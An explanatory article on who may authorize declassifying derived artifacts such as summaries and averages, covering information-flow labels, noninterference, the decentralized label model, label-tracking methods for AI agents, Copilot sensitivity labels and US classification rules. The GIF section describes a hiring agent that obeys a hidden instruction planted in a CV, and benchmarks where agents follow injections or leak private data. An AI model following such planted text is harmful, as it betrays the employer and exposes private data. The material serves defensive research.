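# Declassification: who may authorize a summary, aggregate or anonymized extract to shed its source's protection

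## Labels, derived artifacts and declassification

Declassification is a deliberate decision to lower the protection on some information so that more people may read it. Governments declassify secret files, statistical offices publish averages computed from confidential survey returns, and hospitals give researchers patient records without the names. Each produces a derived artifact, which is anything computed or written from a protected source, such as a summary, an average or an anonymized extract. It usually reveals less than the source, but sometimes just as much, so someone has to decide whether it still needs the source's protection. Computer scientists have studied that decision since the 1970s as part of information-flow control, the study of where information goes once a program has read it. Developers of AI agents have recently taken up their methods.

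Suppose a company keeps its employees' salaries in a file that only the head of human resources and the payroll manager may read. The company wants to publish a report on pay, so the payroll manager asks an AI agent (a program in which a language model opens files, runs calculations and sends messages) for the average salary in the twelve-person engineering department. The agent calculates an average of $84,000. May that number go into the public report?

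### Labels and how they combine

Ordinary file permissions don't help much here. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in their survey *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, point out that access control restricts who opens a file but not what happens to the contents afterwards. The payroll manager was entitled to have the salary file opened, but the $84,000 is now in the agent's working memory with no permissions attached. Information-flow control labels the data instead of the file and carries the label through every computation.

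A confidentiality label records who may read the data, and an integrity label records who may have influenced it, and so how far anyone can trust it. Both labels refer to principals. A principal is a person, role, organization or program that can own a policy, hold authority or be an attacker. For example, the head of human resources, the company, the agent and a rival firm's recruiter who wants to know what the engineers earn are all principals.

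The salary file is secret, and it is trusted because only payroll staff write to it. Suppose the agent also needs a list of who works in engineering, and takes it from a spreadsheet that an outside contractor emailed. That list is public, since anybody may read it, and untrusted, since the contractor could have put anything in it.

Labels are ordered from least to most restrictive. Secret is stricter than public, and untrusted is stricter than trusted because there is less that one can safely do with data a stranger may have altered. In *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic combine the two scales into one order, with public, trusted data at the bottom and secret, untrusted data at the top. A secret, trusted salary file and a public, untrusted contractor's list both lie in between, and neither is stricter than the other. Information may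 move up this order freely but needs special permission to move down.

Data derived from several sources takes the join of their labels, which is a combined label at least as strict as each of them. Secret joined with public gives secret, and trusted joined with untrusted gives untrusted. An average that the agent computes from the salary file and the contractor's list is therefore both secret and untrusted, which is a stricter label than either input has.

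Real systems often need more than two levels of secrecy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) labels each document in an AI agent's environment with the set of people who may read it, and the join of two labels is the overlap of their sets. If the head of human resources and the payroll manager may read the salary file, and the head of human resources and the finance director may read a separate bonus file, only the head of human resources may read a table built from both. One of the paper's rules for outgoing data permits a message only if every recipient may already read what is in it. A public report goes to everyone, so under that rule it can't include the salary average.

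An average of salaries inherits the salaries' label under the rule in Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), which most later work builds on. In her model, the class of a result depends only on the classes of the inputs, whichever function produced it, so a sum, a product and an average of the same secrets are all equally secret. The result must be at least as strict as each input. If a system forbade copying a secret *a* into a public place but allowed someone to put *a* + *b* there, anyone could set *b* to zero and have the copy. Likewise, the "average" salary of a department with one employee is that employee's salary. A system that joins labels by default does not need to work out which computations are harmless, and a computation that only looks harmless cannot remove the protection.

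The case for the default is stronger with language models, because nobody can yet trace which parts of a model's input shaped which parts of its output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, concludes that when a model reads data from several sources, developers can currently only assume that the output carries all of the input labels. *SPA* (2026), a security design for long-running agents, applies this to an isolated language model that has no tools to call. Whatever that model writes takes the combined labels of everything it read, so rewriting by the model does not make an attacker's text trusted or a secret salary public.

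### Noninterference, and why nobody can live with it

If inheritance applies without exception, protected data must have no effect on what outsiders can observe. This requirement is called noninterference. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced the concept for groups of users. One group does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with a given set of commands changes what the second group sees.

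For a single program the test is to run it twice, changing only the secrets, and compare what comes out. In symbols, for a program *C* and any two starting states *s*₁ and *s*₂:

if *s*₁ =ₗ *s*₂, then *C*(*s*₁) ≈ₗ *C*(*s*₂)

Here =ₗ means the two states have the same public data, and ≈ₗ means an outsider who sees only public results cannot tell the two runs apart. The condition has to hold for every such pair of states, so a single successful run cannot prove it.

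The salary average fails the test. If one engineer's pay rises by $12,000 and all the public data stays the same, the average moves from $84,000 to $85,000, and a reader of the report can see the difference. To pass, the agent would have to publish a number that does not depend on the salaries, which would be useless.

Sabelfeld and Sands's *Declassification* gives two more examples of programs that, like one that computes an average, must reveal something secret in order to work. A password check reveals that a guess was wrong even when it refuses the login. The leak is tiny, since one wrong guess at a four-digit code rules out only one of 10,000 possibilities, but someone who can keep guessing will eventually find the code. A system for selling information reveals the entire secret once the buyer has paid. Noninterference rejects all three programs and does not distinguish between ruling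 out one possibility in 10,000 and revealing the whole secret.

If labels can only become stricter, they gradually build up until almost everything a system produces is labeled too strictly for its intended use. Sabelfeld and Myers call this label creep, and say it is why systems that attach labels as they run had proved too restrictive for general use.

The three programs' need for exceptions doesn't make the default wrong, because an exception can only be recognized against a rule. Sabelfeld and Sands make it a principle for any theory of release that full noninterference must still apply where a program contains no declassification. Goguen and Meseguer's theory leaves aside the problem of people inferring forbidden information from information they are allowed to have, a limit that matters a good deal for averages. So even a system that enforces its labels perfectly offers no assurance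 about what a reader can deduce from a released figure.

### Declassification and endorsement

In a labelled system, declassification means deliberately lowering a confidentiality label. Its counterpart for trust is endorsement, which means deliberately treating untrusted data as trusted for some purpose. If a payroll clerk checks the contractor's list against the company's records and accepts it, the clerk has endorsed it, and the agent may then use it to pick out the engineers' salaries.

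Neither declassifying data nor endorsing it (vouching for it) changes the data itself. In the small programming language that Myers and colleagues use, the declassify operation returns its input unchanged, with only the label altered. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of AI agents, treats endorsement the same way. In one of its test cases, endorsing a secret password returns the same password, still secret, which shows that endorsement and declassification are separate acts.

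Summarizing does the reverse. It changes the data and leaves the protection where it was.

| Operation | Data | Confidentiality label | Integrity label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, summarizing or rewriting | Changes | Join of the sources' labels | Join of the sources' labels |
| Declassification | Stays the same | Becomes less strict | Stays the same |
| Endorsement | Stays the same | Stays the same | Becomes more trusted |

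People run these operations together all the time. Someone strips the names from a file, or boils forty pages down to one, and the result feels releasable because so much has gone. Perhaps it is. But the stripping was editing, and editing does not give the editor any right to publish. The agent that computed $84,000 has produced a secret number, and it remains secret until a principal with the authority to lift the label does so. (A trusted label, for its part, does not guarantee that the number is right. As Sabelfeld and Myers observe, a system can ruin the integrity of its data with no outside help, simply by computing it incorrectly.)

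Recent designs for AI agents treat release as a separate step. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents under restricted permissions, joins labels conservatively and then allows a one-time release tied to a particular actor, destination, content and version of the sources. If the salary file changed after approval, the approval would no longer apply. Kolluri and colleagues let their agent ask its user to endorse untrusted data, and considered a matching option to ask for declassification but decided against it. In their view, whether private information should go out depends so heavily on the situation that it is better for a person to approve each outgoing action than to lift the label once for every later use. They did not test this design judgment against the alternative, but it fits the salary case well. The average engineering salary may be fine to include in the annual report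 but not in a message to the recruiter, and lifting the label would allow both.

### Four questions about any release

Researchers had proposed many definitions of safe declassification, often with little connection between them. Sabelfeld and Sands sorted these by the question each one addresses: what information is released, who releases it, where in the system the release happens, and when. For the salary report, the answers might be as follows.

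- What: the average for engineering, and nothing else about the twelve salaries.
- Who: the head of human resources, and not the agent or whoever typed the request.
- Where: through the one step that writes figures into the report, and not through the agent's logs or emails.
- When: after payroll has closed the year's accounts and the board has approved the report.

The "what" answer can be stated exactly by weakening noninterference. Noninterference requires any two salary files to produce the same public result. The weaker rule requires this only of files with the same engineering average, so an outsider may learn the average but nothing more. If $5,000 moves from one engineer's salary to another's, the report must stay the same.

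A system can meet that condition and still fail on "where". Sabelfeld and Sands describe a program whose official release step sits in a branch that never runs, while an ordinary line of code elsewhere sends out the same value. The program reveals only what the policy permits, but by a route that nobody approved. They also considered adding "how" and "why" to the list. They thought the other questions already covered "how", and they left out "why" because the reasons for a release belong to a stage before anyone writes code. Leaving out "why" is sensible for a theory of programs, but the reason will probably be a large part of the decision for the head of human resources.

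For an organization that has to approve releases, the central question is who may authorize them, but the answer is useful only if it also specifies what they may release. A limit on what may be released also fails if it doesn't specify who controls the release. Sabelfeld and Sands show this second problem with a credit card example. A policy lets a shop's records reveal at most four digits of a card number per purchase, but doesn't specify who chooses the digits. An attacker who can choose them asks for a different four each time and has the full sixteen-digit number after four purchases. This is laundering, which means getting a secret out through a release channel that was meant for other data. A release channel is any mechanism through which data may leave protection by declassification.

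Robust declassification requires that an attacker can affect neither what is released nor whether anything is released. The condition concerns who controls the release, and Sabelfeld and Sands note that any leak counts as intended under it if the attacker has no influence over that leak. For example, a script by the head of human resources that posted the entire salary file online would meet the condition if no outsider could tamper with it.

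A summary can reveal protected data even when the right person approved it. Suppose the head of human resources approves "department averages" for the report, with engineering in mind, and the legal department has two employees. One of them earns $80,000 and reads that the average is $84,000, so they can calculate that their colleague earns $88,000 (2 × $84,000 − $80,000). In larger departments, a similar subtraction can reveal someone's salary if the company publishes one average before they leave and another afterwards. The head of human resources acted within their authority, but approved a category of figures without knowing what each one would reveal.

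## Working out what protection a derived artifact inherits

A release needs someone's approval only if the artifact carries protected information. Suppose that after calculating the engineering average, the agent drafts a notice telling all staff that December pay will arrive on the 23rd, with the salary file still in its working memory. The average depends on the salaries and the notice almost certainly doesn't, but a system that tracks only what the agent has read treats them the same way.

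There are two ways to justify publishing a derived artifact. One is to show that it does not depend on the secret. This requires evidence but no authority, because no protected information would be released. The payday notice can be published on this basis. The other is to get permission to release it even though it does depend on the secret, which only a principal with authority over the secret can give. The average needs this permission.

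These are easy to confuse. An analyst who shows that an average reveals little about any one salary has made a good case for releasing it, but has not authorized its release. The opposite mistake is to ask the head of human resources to declassify the payday notice. They would be using their authority to settle a question of fact, and after dozens of such requests they would probably stop reading them.

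### How one secret document spreads

For a language model, the cautious default of joining labels covers everything in the model's context, which is all the text available to the model when it writes. The following example tracks confidentiality labels as an agent works through an ordinary afternoon under that rule, when only the salary file is secret.

| What the agent writes | What is in its context | Label | Uses salary data? |
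|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering average | Salary file, list of engineers | Secret | Yes |
| Payday notice | The same, plus holiday calendar and payroll timetable | Secret | No |
| Spanish version of the notice | Payday notice | Secret | No |
| Staff newsletter | Spanish notice, three public articles | Secret | No |

One of the seven source documents is secret, but label creep has left all four outputs labeled secret. Starting a new session for the translation did not help, because the notice kept its label. The company now needs permission to publish a newsletter that contains no salary data.

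It is hard to improve on the cautious rule by analyzing the model more carefully. Any word of a language model's input may affect any word of its output, at least slightly, so a strict search for dependence finds it everywhere. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *GIF* that noninterference is therefore too strong a target for AI agents. Researchers have tried to get around this by either producing a new output that the secret could not have affected or measuring how much the secret affected the existing one.

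### Regenerating the output without the secret

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose a method called permissive label propagation. It works as follows:

1. The system runs the model on all the documents and keeps the answer.
2. It sets aside the documents with the strictest labels and checks how likely the model would be to write the same answer from the rest.
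3. If the answer remains nearly as likely, the system runs the model again on the remaining documents alone.
4. It throws away the first answer and returns the new one, with the less strict label.

The check in step 2 uses perplexity, which is one divided by the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gives to each token, or word fragment, of the answer. Perplexity is lower when the answer is more predictable. Suppose the tokens of the payday notice have an average probability of 0.80 with every document in view and 0.78 without the salary file. Perplexity then rises from 1.25 to about 1.28. This increase is well within the tolerance of 0.2 that Siddiqui and colleagues used in their test with AI agents, so the system regenerates the notice and labels it public. Without the salary file, however, the model has little basis for predicting the engineering average of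 $84,000. If the average probability of that answer's tokens fell to 0.01, perplexity would rise to 100 and the engineering average would stay secret.

Step 3 makes the method safe because the system returns only text from a run that never had the excluded documents. The check in step 2 is only an estimate, and an attacker might fool it with a prompt injection, which is text planted in material an AI agent reads so that the agent follows the planter's instructions. If the estimate is wrong, the new answer may be worse than the old one, but it can't contain anything from the salary file. The same guarantee would hold if the system asked the model which documents to exclude, or chose them at random, as long as it then regenerated the answer without them.

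A small dependence on the salary file remains. The system consulted the file when it decided whether to relax the label, so anyone who sees a public answer can infer that the file made little difference to it. A simpler procedure avoids this. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that if the required label is known in advance, the system can skip the search and retrieve only documents at or below that label. An agent writing a public newsletter, for example, could work only from public documents. The search is useful when nobody knows yet where the output will go, as with an email that the recipient may forward.

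Siddiqui and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data. They made up personal records, spread them over documents that each had its own label, and gave the model fourteen documents per question. That allows 16,384 combinations of labels, and the method found exactly the right labels for 86% of the questions. When prompted to name the documents it had used, the smaller of two Llama 2 models was right 2% of the time and the larger 13%.

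The other two tests dealt with integrity. In one, the model answered questions about pairs of trusted and untrusted news articles, and for 647 questions the trusted article alone was enough. The method detected this in 57% of those cases with the smaller model and only 39% with the larger. About 23% of the labels it relaxed with the smaller model should have stayed strict, though regeneration kept the untrusted articles out of those answers too. In the last test, the method found a better label in 17 of the 20 agent conversations where one was possible with the smaller model, and in 19 with the larger. The regenerated answers there matched the reference answers about as well as the originals had. When the untrusted source was necessary, answers written without it were much worse.

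These are old models and the agent test is small, so the percentages are weak evidence of what a current system would achieve, but the guarantee from regeneration doesn't depend on them. The method needs extra model runs, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the number of documents. With two labels, secret and public, a single comparison is enough. An attacker can add distracting documents until the system can no longer improve the label, which makes the output less useful but exposes nothing.

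### Measuring how much flows

Geometric Information Flow (GIF), which Štorek and colleagues published in June 2026, estimates how strongly each part of the input affected the output, without changing the output. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. GIF slightly changes the embeddings of one span of the input, such as a sentence, and measures how much the model's probabilities for the next token change. If they barely change, little information flows from that span.

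The quantity behind this is mutual information, a standard measure of how much one random quantity reveals about another. Let *U* be a small random nudge to the span and *Y* the next token. Their mutual information *I*(*U*; *Y*) is zero if the nudge has no effect on the token, and rises as the effect grows. Calculating it exactly for a large model is impractical, so GIF replaces the model with a simpler mathematical channel that behaves almost identically for small nudges. The flow through that channel is

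GIF = ½ Σ log₂(1 + *τs*ᵢ)

where *τ* sets the size of the nudges and each *s*ᵢ is the sensitivity of the output to nudges in one direction. A direction that has no effect adds nothing to the sum, and one with *τs*ᵢ = 3 adds one bit (½ log₂ 4). Štorek and colleagues proved, with a proof checked in the Lean proof language, that

*I*(*U*; *Y*) ≤ GIF + *o*(*τ*)

The last term is an error that shrinks faster than *τ* as the nudges get smaller, so GIF does not meaningfully understate the flow when the nudges are small enough.

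The main example is a hiring agent that a company instructs to recommend only candidates with at least five years of professional experience in Python and machine learning. One applicant has two years of JavaScript, but the CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent does so. GIF attributes 82 bits of the recommendation to the planted instruction, about three times the 27 bits it attributes to the company's criteria, and 16 bits to the rest of the context.

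That is an integrity failure, since untrusted text controlled a trusted decision. The same measurement works for confidentiality when applied to flow from secret input to public output. In another example, an agent turns a user's private notes into a public Reddit comment that names the user's neighbor but leaves out a home address. GIF measures zero flow from the address, while a rival method attributes 9% to it. The rival method uses attention weights, which roughly indicate how much the model draws on each part of its input.

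Štorek and colleagues tested GIF on logs from six open-weight models in three benchmarks. AgentDojo and MSB contain prompt injections, while AgentDAM tests whether web agents leak private information. GIF ranked the input tokens by influence, and the researchers checked whether planted or private text ranked higher in runs where the agent broke the rules than in runs where it didn't. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, GIF's average score using the top 50 tokens was 0.91 on AgentDojo, 0.92 on MSB and 0.75 on AgentDAM. The attention-based method did clearly worse, scoring 0.84, 0.76 and 0.57. GIF was weakest on private information, which is the case that matters for declassification.

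They also asked GPT-5.5 to identify the influential text directly. GIF scored about 11% higher on average on the same scale, and it cost about $16 per model tested, compared with $148 for GPT-5.5.

High influence is not necessarily harmful, since an agent booking a doctor's appointment has to use the patient's name. So GIF passes its most influential spans to a second language model, which reads them alongside the task and answers allow or deny. The weakest judge, a small open model called Qwen 3 8B, benefited most from seeing one to three highlighted spans instead of the full log. Its F1 score, which combines how many violations it catches with how many of its alarms are correct, rose by 9–12%. On F2, which gives more weight to catching violations, the average gain was up to 17%. With three spans, Qwen matched GPT-5.5 on the two prompt-injection benchmarks at less than an eightieth of the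 cost. Across all the judges, performance ranged from 0.97 to 1.22 times what the same model achieved with the full log.

Štorek and colleagues accurately call the judge a "declassifier". GIF supplies evidence about dependence, but an "allow" verdict means that the dependence is acceptable, and so grants permission. Better evidence improves the verdicts but doesn't show that the judge has the authority to give them.

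GIF's mathematical guarantee covers only how small changes to one span of one fixed prompt affect one output token. This is much narrower than guaranteeing that the output does not depend on the secret. Suppose the agent writes "No engineer earns more than $150,000." The sentence reveals something about all twelve salaries, but small changes to the embeddings of an $84,000 salary might barely affect it, so GIF could report almost no flow. Changing that salary to $160,000 would make the sentence false, but that change is too large for the guarantee to cover. A noninterference check would detect the leak because it compares every possible salary file.

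The guarantee also assumes that the model responds smoothly near the prompt. The working system estimates the score by random sampling, so in practice the bound holds only with high probability. The Lean proof certifies the mathematics, not any deployed model. The researchers found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could stand in for one 200 times larger, changing F1 by at most 0.7 points. That is useful for companies that can't inspect the model they rent, but it is an experimental result, and the theorem doesn't extend from one model to another. The experiments used rankings of tokens, not raw scores, so they didn't test a rule such as "release anything under five bits".

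GIF is therefore a good way to find outputs that need a closer look. Regenerating the payday notice from public documents is stronger evidence than a low GIF score that the notice doesn't depend on the salary file.

### Labels in office software

Microsoft 365 uses a version of the cautious rule. Organizations attach sensitivity labels such as "Confidential" to files and emails, and rank the labels by priority. When Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, writes something new from several labeled files, the result inherits the label with the highest priority. The inherited label replaces a lower one, even one a person chose by hand, but never a higher one.

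In *Copilot Created the Document* (2026), the IT consultant Julian Kusenberg asked Copilot to turn a "Highly Confidential" conversation about a fictional company acquisition into a Word report. The report got the same label. Copilot had copied it from the source material, as the cautious rule requires, without assessing how sensitive the report itself was.

Applying the highest-priority label can protect a combined document less than a join would. Suppose a company ranks "Finance only" above "HR only", and Copilot combines a file of each kind. A join would admit only people who may read both files. The priority rule labels the result "Finance only", so finance staff could read material from an HR file that was closed to them. Companies don't have this problem if each label admits only some of the people admitted by the label below it.

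Inheritance also has gaps. Microsoft's documentation from before July 2026 lists several:

- A label on a whole team or site does not pass to the items inside it, so a summary of chat messages from a "Confidential" team carries no label.
- Copilot does not recognize the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats.
- The label on a meeting invitation covers its text but not its date or recipients.

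If Copilot can't apply an inherited label to an existing document, it does not insert the text, which is a safe failure. If it can't label a newly generated file, Kusenberg reports, it notifies the user, who is supposed to fix the label before sharing it. Audio summaries take the strictest source label when the user saves them to OneDrive, but as of October 2026 those that stay in a Copilot notebook have no label, according to Windows Forum's *Copilot Audio Overview Inherits Strictest Purview Label When Saved to OneDrive* (2026).

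Copilot in Word has passed on sensitivity labels since early 2024, but the files Copilot generated did not inherit labels automatically until July 1, 2026, according to Microsoft release notes that Kusenberg cites. Before then, a user could unintentionally turn a highly confidential conversation into an unlabeled document. Microsoft's *Manage Sensitivity Labels for Agent Embedded File Content* warns administrators that agents whose output loses its labels become "a label-stripping mechanism".

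The best-documented failure happened one step earlier, when Copilot read the sources. Fox News reported that a bug, starting on January 21, 2026, caused Copilot Chat to read and summarize confidential emails in users' Sent and Draft folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* quotes a notice in which Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot was "incorrectly" processing messages with a confidential label. According to CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails*, Microsoft fixed the bug with a configuration update and said that nobody had received a summary of emails they weren't already entitled to read. Even if that is true, the emails were correctly labeled, and the labels should have kept Copilot from processing them at all.

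## Finding who has the authority to release it

The engineering average depends on the salaries, so the company needs permission to publish it. If all the salaries are in one file with one owner, the head of human resources (HR), then that person decides. But many derived artifacts draw on several files, whose owners may not trust each other or answer to the same boss.

Earlier information-flow systems left declassification to a program that everyone had to trust. In *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (1997), Myers and Liskov proposed letting each owner release their own data and nobody else's. They refined the idea in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (2000).

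### Labels that name their owners

A label in this model is a list of policies, each naming an owner and the readers that owner allows. A person can read the data only if every policy permits it. Data derived from several sources carries the join of their labels, which contains all of their policies.

Suppose the company suspects that overtime is making people ill, and asks the agent for a one-page summary based on two files. HR owns the overtime records, and allows HR itself, the payroll manager and the safety officer to read them. An outside clinic owns the staff's medical records, and allows only the clinic and the safety officer. The summary's label is therefore

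{HR: HR, payroll, safety; clinic: clinic, safety}

HR and the clinic each supplied half the data, but only the safety officer may read the summary, because no one else is on both lists of permitted readers.

An owner who agrees to publication removes their own policy from the label:

| Who agrees to publication | Policies that remain | Who may read the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | HR: HR, payroll, safety; clinic: clinic, safety | Safety officer |
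| HR only | clinic: clinic, safety | Clinic, safety officer |
| Clinic only | HR: HR, payroll, safety | HR, payroll manager, safety officer |
| Both | None | Everyone |

If HR alone agrees, the clinic gains access but HR still has none. HR has dropped only its own objection to others reading about overtime, and the clinic hasn't agreed to let HR read about illnesses.

Owners can also add a reader without publishing the summary, but they must all add the same one. If HR adds the board of directors and the clinic adds the company's insurer, the safety officer is still the only reader. The board may read the summary only if the clinic adds the board too.

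Kolluri and colleagues' labels for AI agents also use the overlap of the reader lists, but they record only that overlap. If a label lists only the safety officer, nobody can tell from it what HR's consent would change. Myers and Liskov keep each owner's list separate for this reason.

The general rule for declassification fits on one line. Let *L*₁ be the current label and *L*₂ the proposed one, and write ⊑ for "no stricter than" and ⊔ for the join. A program may replace *L*₁ with *L*₂ if

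*L*₁ ⊑ *L*₂ ⊔ *L*ₐ

Here *L*ₐ contains one policy for each principal whose authority the program has, with that principal as the owner and no readers. This is the strictest policy an owner can set, so it compensates for any loosening or removal of that owner's policy in *L*₂. Suppose a program with only HR's authority tries to publish the summary. *L*₂ is then empty, so the right-hand side is {HR: nobody}. That is stricter than HR's old policy but includes no policy from the clinic, so the program may not publish. If *L*₂ keeps the clinic's policy, the change is allowed.

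### Acting for someone else

A department can't sign anything, so someone has to act for it. In the decentralized model, a principal who acts for another has all of the other's powers. If the head of HR acts for HR and a deputy acts for the head, the deputy also acts for HR. Similarly, each member of a group acts for the group. A person with two jobs can have a separate role for each, which helps prevent accidental data leaks between them.

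The label therefore only partly determines who can release a summary. If the clinic were a department of the company, and the chief executive could act for every department, the chief executive could publish the overtime summary without anyone else's approval. But the clinic is a separate business, so the chief executive's seniority doesn't confer that power. Only the clinic's own authority can appoint someone to act for it, so no central office needs to control the appointments.

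In its basic form, acting for someone carries all of their authority, so anyone who can read on HR's behalf can also declassify on HR's behalf. The payroll manager's agent would then have more authority than it needs, because it has to read salaries but not publish them. Myers and Liskov note that acting for someone can be split into separate "reads for" and "declassifies for" relations. Under their rules, a program with no authority at all can still do useful work, because it may compute with data it has no right to release as long as the results keep their labels.

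Their main example is a taxpayer called Bob, who sends his figures to a tax program called WebTax. The firm that supplies WebTax has a private database that might contain secret methods for reducing tax. Bob allows only himself to read his figures and the firm allows only itself to read the database, so nobody may read the program's intermediate results. When the tax form is finished, a small routine with the firm's authority removes the firm's policy from it, so Bob can read it. The rest of the program runs with no authority, which limits the damage a bug there can do.

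The firm still has to judge how much a tax form reveals about the database. Bob might learn a lot by submitting many returns and comparing the results. Myers and Liskov suggest that the firm charge more for each form than the leaked information is worth to him.

An AI agent could follow the same pattern. The language model would read the files and write the summary but have no authority to release anything. A much smaller program would remove a policy once the policy's owner agreed.

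### Who may declassify US government secrets

American official secrecy also leaves authority with the source of the information, but here the owners are offices in a single hierarchy. President Obama set the current rules in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), and the Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, supervises how agencies apply them. An official with "original classification authority" has written permission to decide that information is Confidential, Secret or Top Secret in the first place. The following people may declassify it:

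- the official who classified it, if they are still in the same post and still have classification authority
- that official's current successor, if the successor has classification authority
- a supervisor of either one, if the supervisor has classification authority
- an official to whom the head of the originating agency, or its senior official for classification, has delegated declassification authority in writing

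The order is still in force. The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (March 30, 2026) lists it among the orders agencies must follow when using AI. Under the notice, staff may not enter classified information into an AI system connected to the internet or to any other environment not approved for such information. In September 2026, the government released records through an appeals panel that the order established.

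Summarizing classified documents doesn't give someone the authority to declassify the summary. This work is called derivative classification, which means restating classified information in a new form and marking the result to match the source. People who do it don't need classification authority because they are only repeating someone else's decision, whereas removing the marking would be a new decision.

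A summarizer who draws on several sources must list them all and use the latest of their declassification dates. If one report is due for declassification in 2030 and another in 2035, a summary of both stays classified until 2035.

In 2017, the last year with usable government-wide data, derivative classification decisions outnumbered original ones by more than 800 to one. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports 49 million derivative decisions and 58,501 original ones. If everyone who copied a marking could also remove it, almost anyone who had written about a secret could release it.

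Summarizers have other options. Executive Order 13526 lets anyone with authorized access challenge a marking they think is wrong, forbids retaliation, and guarantees a chance of impartial review. Agencies must also indicate which portions of a document are classified, so a summarizer can often use only the unclassified portions to write a summary that needs no declassification.

This doesn't always work, because harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined. Suppose a road closure, a fuel delivery and a notice canceling leave are all public, but together they reveal the date of a military operation. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that the separate items don't, and that connection meets the usual standards for classification. Even an agent that applied the join rule perfectly would label the compilation public, because under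 that rule any combination of public items is public.

Classifying a compilation is a new decision, so it needs original classification authority. An employee who lacks that authority but thinks they have produced something secret must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. An AI agent that combines public documents could similarly hold back a worrying result until a person with authority has reviewed it.

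### Release after 25 years

With some exceptions, anyone may ask an agency to review a particular classified document. If a record has permanent historical value, its classification ends automatically, without a request, on December 31 of the year it turns 25. Such a record from March 2001 becomes unclassified on December 31, 2026, even if nobody has opened it since.

In effect, the president gave permission in advance for all records of a certain age. If officials do nothing, a record stays secret until the deadline and then becomes unclassified. Myers and Liskov's labels have no such deadline, so an owner's policy stays in place until someone with that owner's authority changes it.

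An agency head can exempt specific information for one of nine reasons. For example, its release might expose an intelligence source, help someone build weapons of mass destruction or reveal war plans still in effect. The agency must normally give at least a year's notice, explain why the information still needs protection and propose a new date. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel can reject the exemption, but the agency head may then appeal to the president.

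Most exempted records are declassified after 50 years. The main exceptions are records that would reveal the identity of a human source or the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Keeping a record classified past 75 years requires the panel's formal approval. Privacy law and other statutes may still prevent the release of information in a declassified record.

### When a summary has several owners

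Myers and Liskov give each owner a veto, so HR can't override the clinic by being larger or more senior. But every additional owner makes a release less likely. If ten owners decide independently and each approves 95% of reasonable requests, all ten approve only about 60% of them (0.95¹⁰).

Government agencies can similarly veto the release of their own information from one another's files. Harper's Knight First Amendment Institute article describes a case in which the State Department approved a document for declassification and the CIA overruled it. The National Archives generally has to send records back to the agency that created them, which may refer parts to several other agencies for their own reviews. Harper blames this process for decades-long delays in releasing records. The 2009 order created a National Declassification Center partly to coordinate these referrals. According to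 the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, the center was tasked with clearing a backlog of more than 400 million pages, though the vetoes may not have caused all of it.

A summary can make such a review manageable. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks wrote a 7,000-word summary of the president's daily intelligence briefings that mentioned al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden, Afghanistan or related topics in the three years before the attacks. In *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026), the Public Interest Declassification Board, an official advisory body, explained that it had asked for the summary instead of all the briefings because reviewing the briefings would have meant examining a large volume of highly sensitive records at several agencies.

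The commission's summary left less text to review, but it was still protected and needed permission for release. The board appealed to the panel in 2022, and the government released the summary on September 11, 2026. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026) credits nearly two decades of advocacy and thanks the officials who reviewed the released records line by line.

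The appeals panel is a central authority that gives the agencies that own the information a say. The Departments of Defense, Justice and State each have a member, as do the national security advisor, the National Archives and the intelligence director's office. The CIA may send a voting member when its own information is at issue. An agency that loses can appeal to the president, and the information stays classified during the appeal.

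A single official with central authority could act much faster, but might not recognize what a document gives away. *Trump says he directed Pulte to 'declassify whatever you want'* (Lim, 2026) reports Trump's account of giving that instruction to Bill Pulte, the acting director of national intelligence. A former official quoted in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) warned that careless use of this power could ruin cyber exploits, damage foreign relationships and get people killed. Under the 2009 order, the director may declassify information about intelligence sources and methods only after consulting the head of the agency or department it came from, who can explain the danger but cannot veto the decision.

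Owners can also refuse for bad reasons. The order forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, and the director of the Information Security Oversight Office can require an agency to declassify information it classified in violation of the rules. A harder case is information that meets the standards for secrecy but is of strong public interest. The agency's head or senior classification official then decides whether to declassify it. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues in *On Declassification of “Properly Classified” Information* that the agency that chose secrecy should not be the only one to decide whether to end it.

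A deadline can soften a veto without abolishing it. When the National Declassification Center refers an old record to an agency for review, the agency has a year to give a final answer. If it doesn't, its information in that record is automatically declassified. The agency can still refuse, but it can't block a release by ignoring the request. This seems a good rule for records that are 25 years old but a dangerous one for recent medical files, where a missed email could expose a patient. Harper would go further and let the National Archives itself declassify other agencies' old records.

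Owners who work together can also relax the rule in advance. *Decentralized Robustness* (Chong and Myers, 2006) added policies to the label model that let a person read data if either of two policies allows it. Under such a policy, HR, the clinic, the payroll manager and the safety officer could all read the overtime summary. HR and the clinic would both have to consent to changing the label from "both must allow" to "either may allow", so neither could lose its veto without agreeing.

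### When an owner no longer exists

Suppose the clinic goes out of business after the agent has written the summary. The clinic's policy stays on the label, and only someone who can act for the clinic may remove it. Only the clinic can give someone that authority, and it can't do so after it closes. Unless the clinic named a successor before then, the safety officer will remain the only permitted reader, however harmless the summary becomes.

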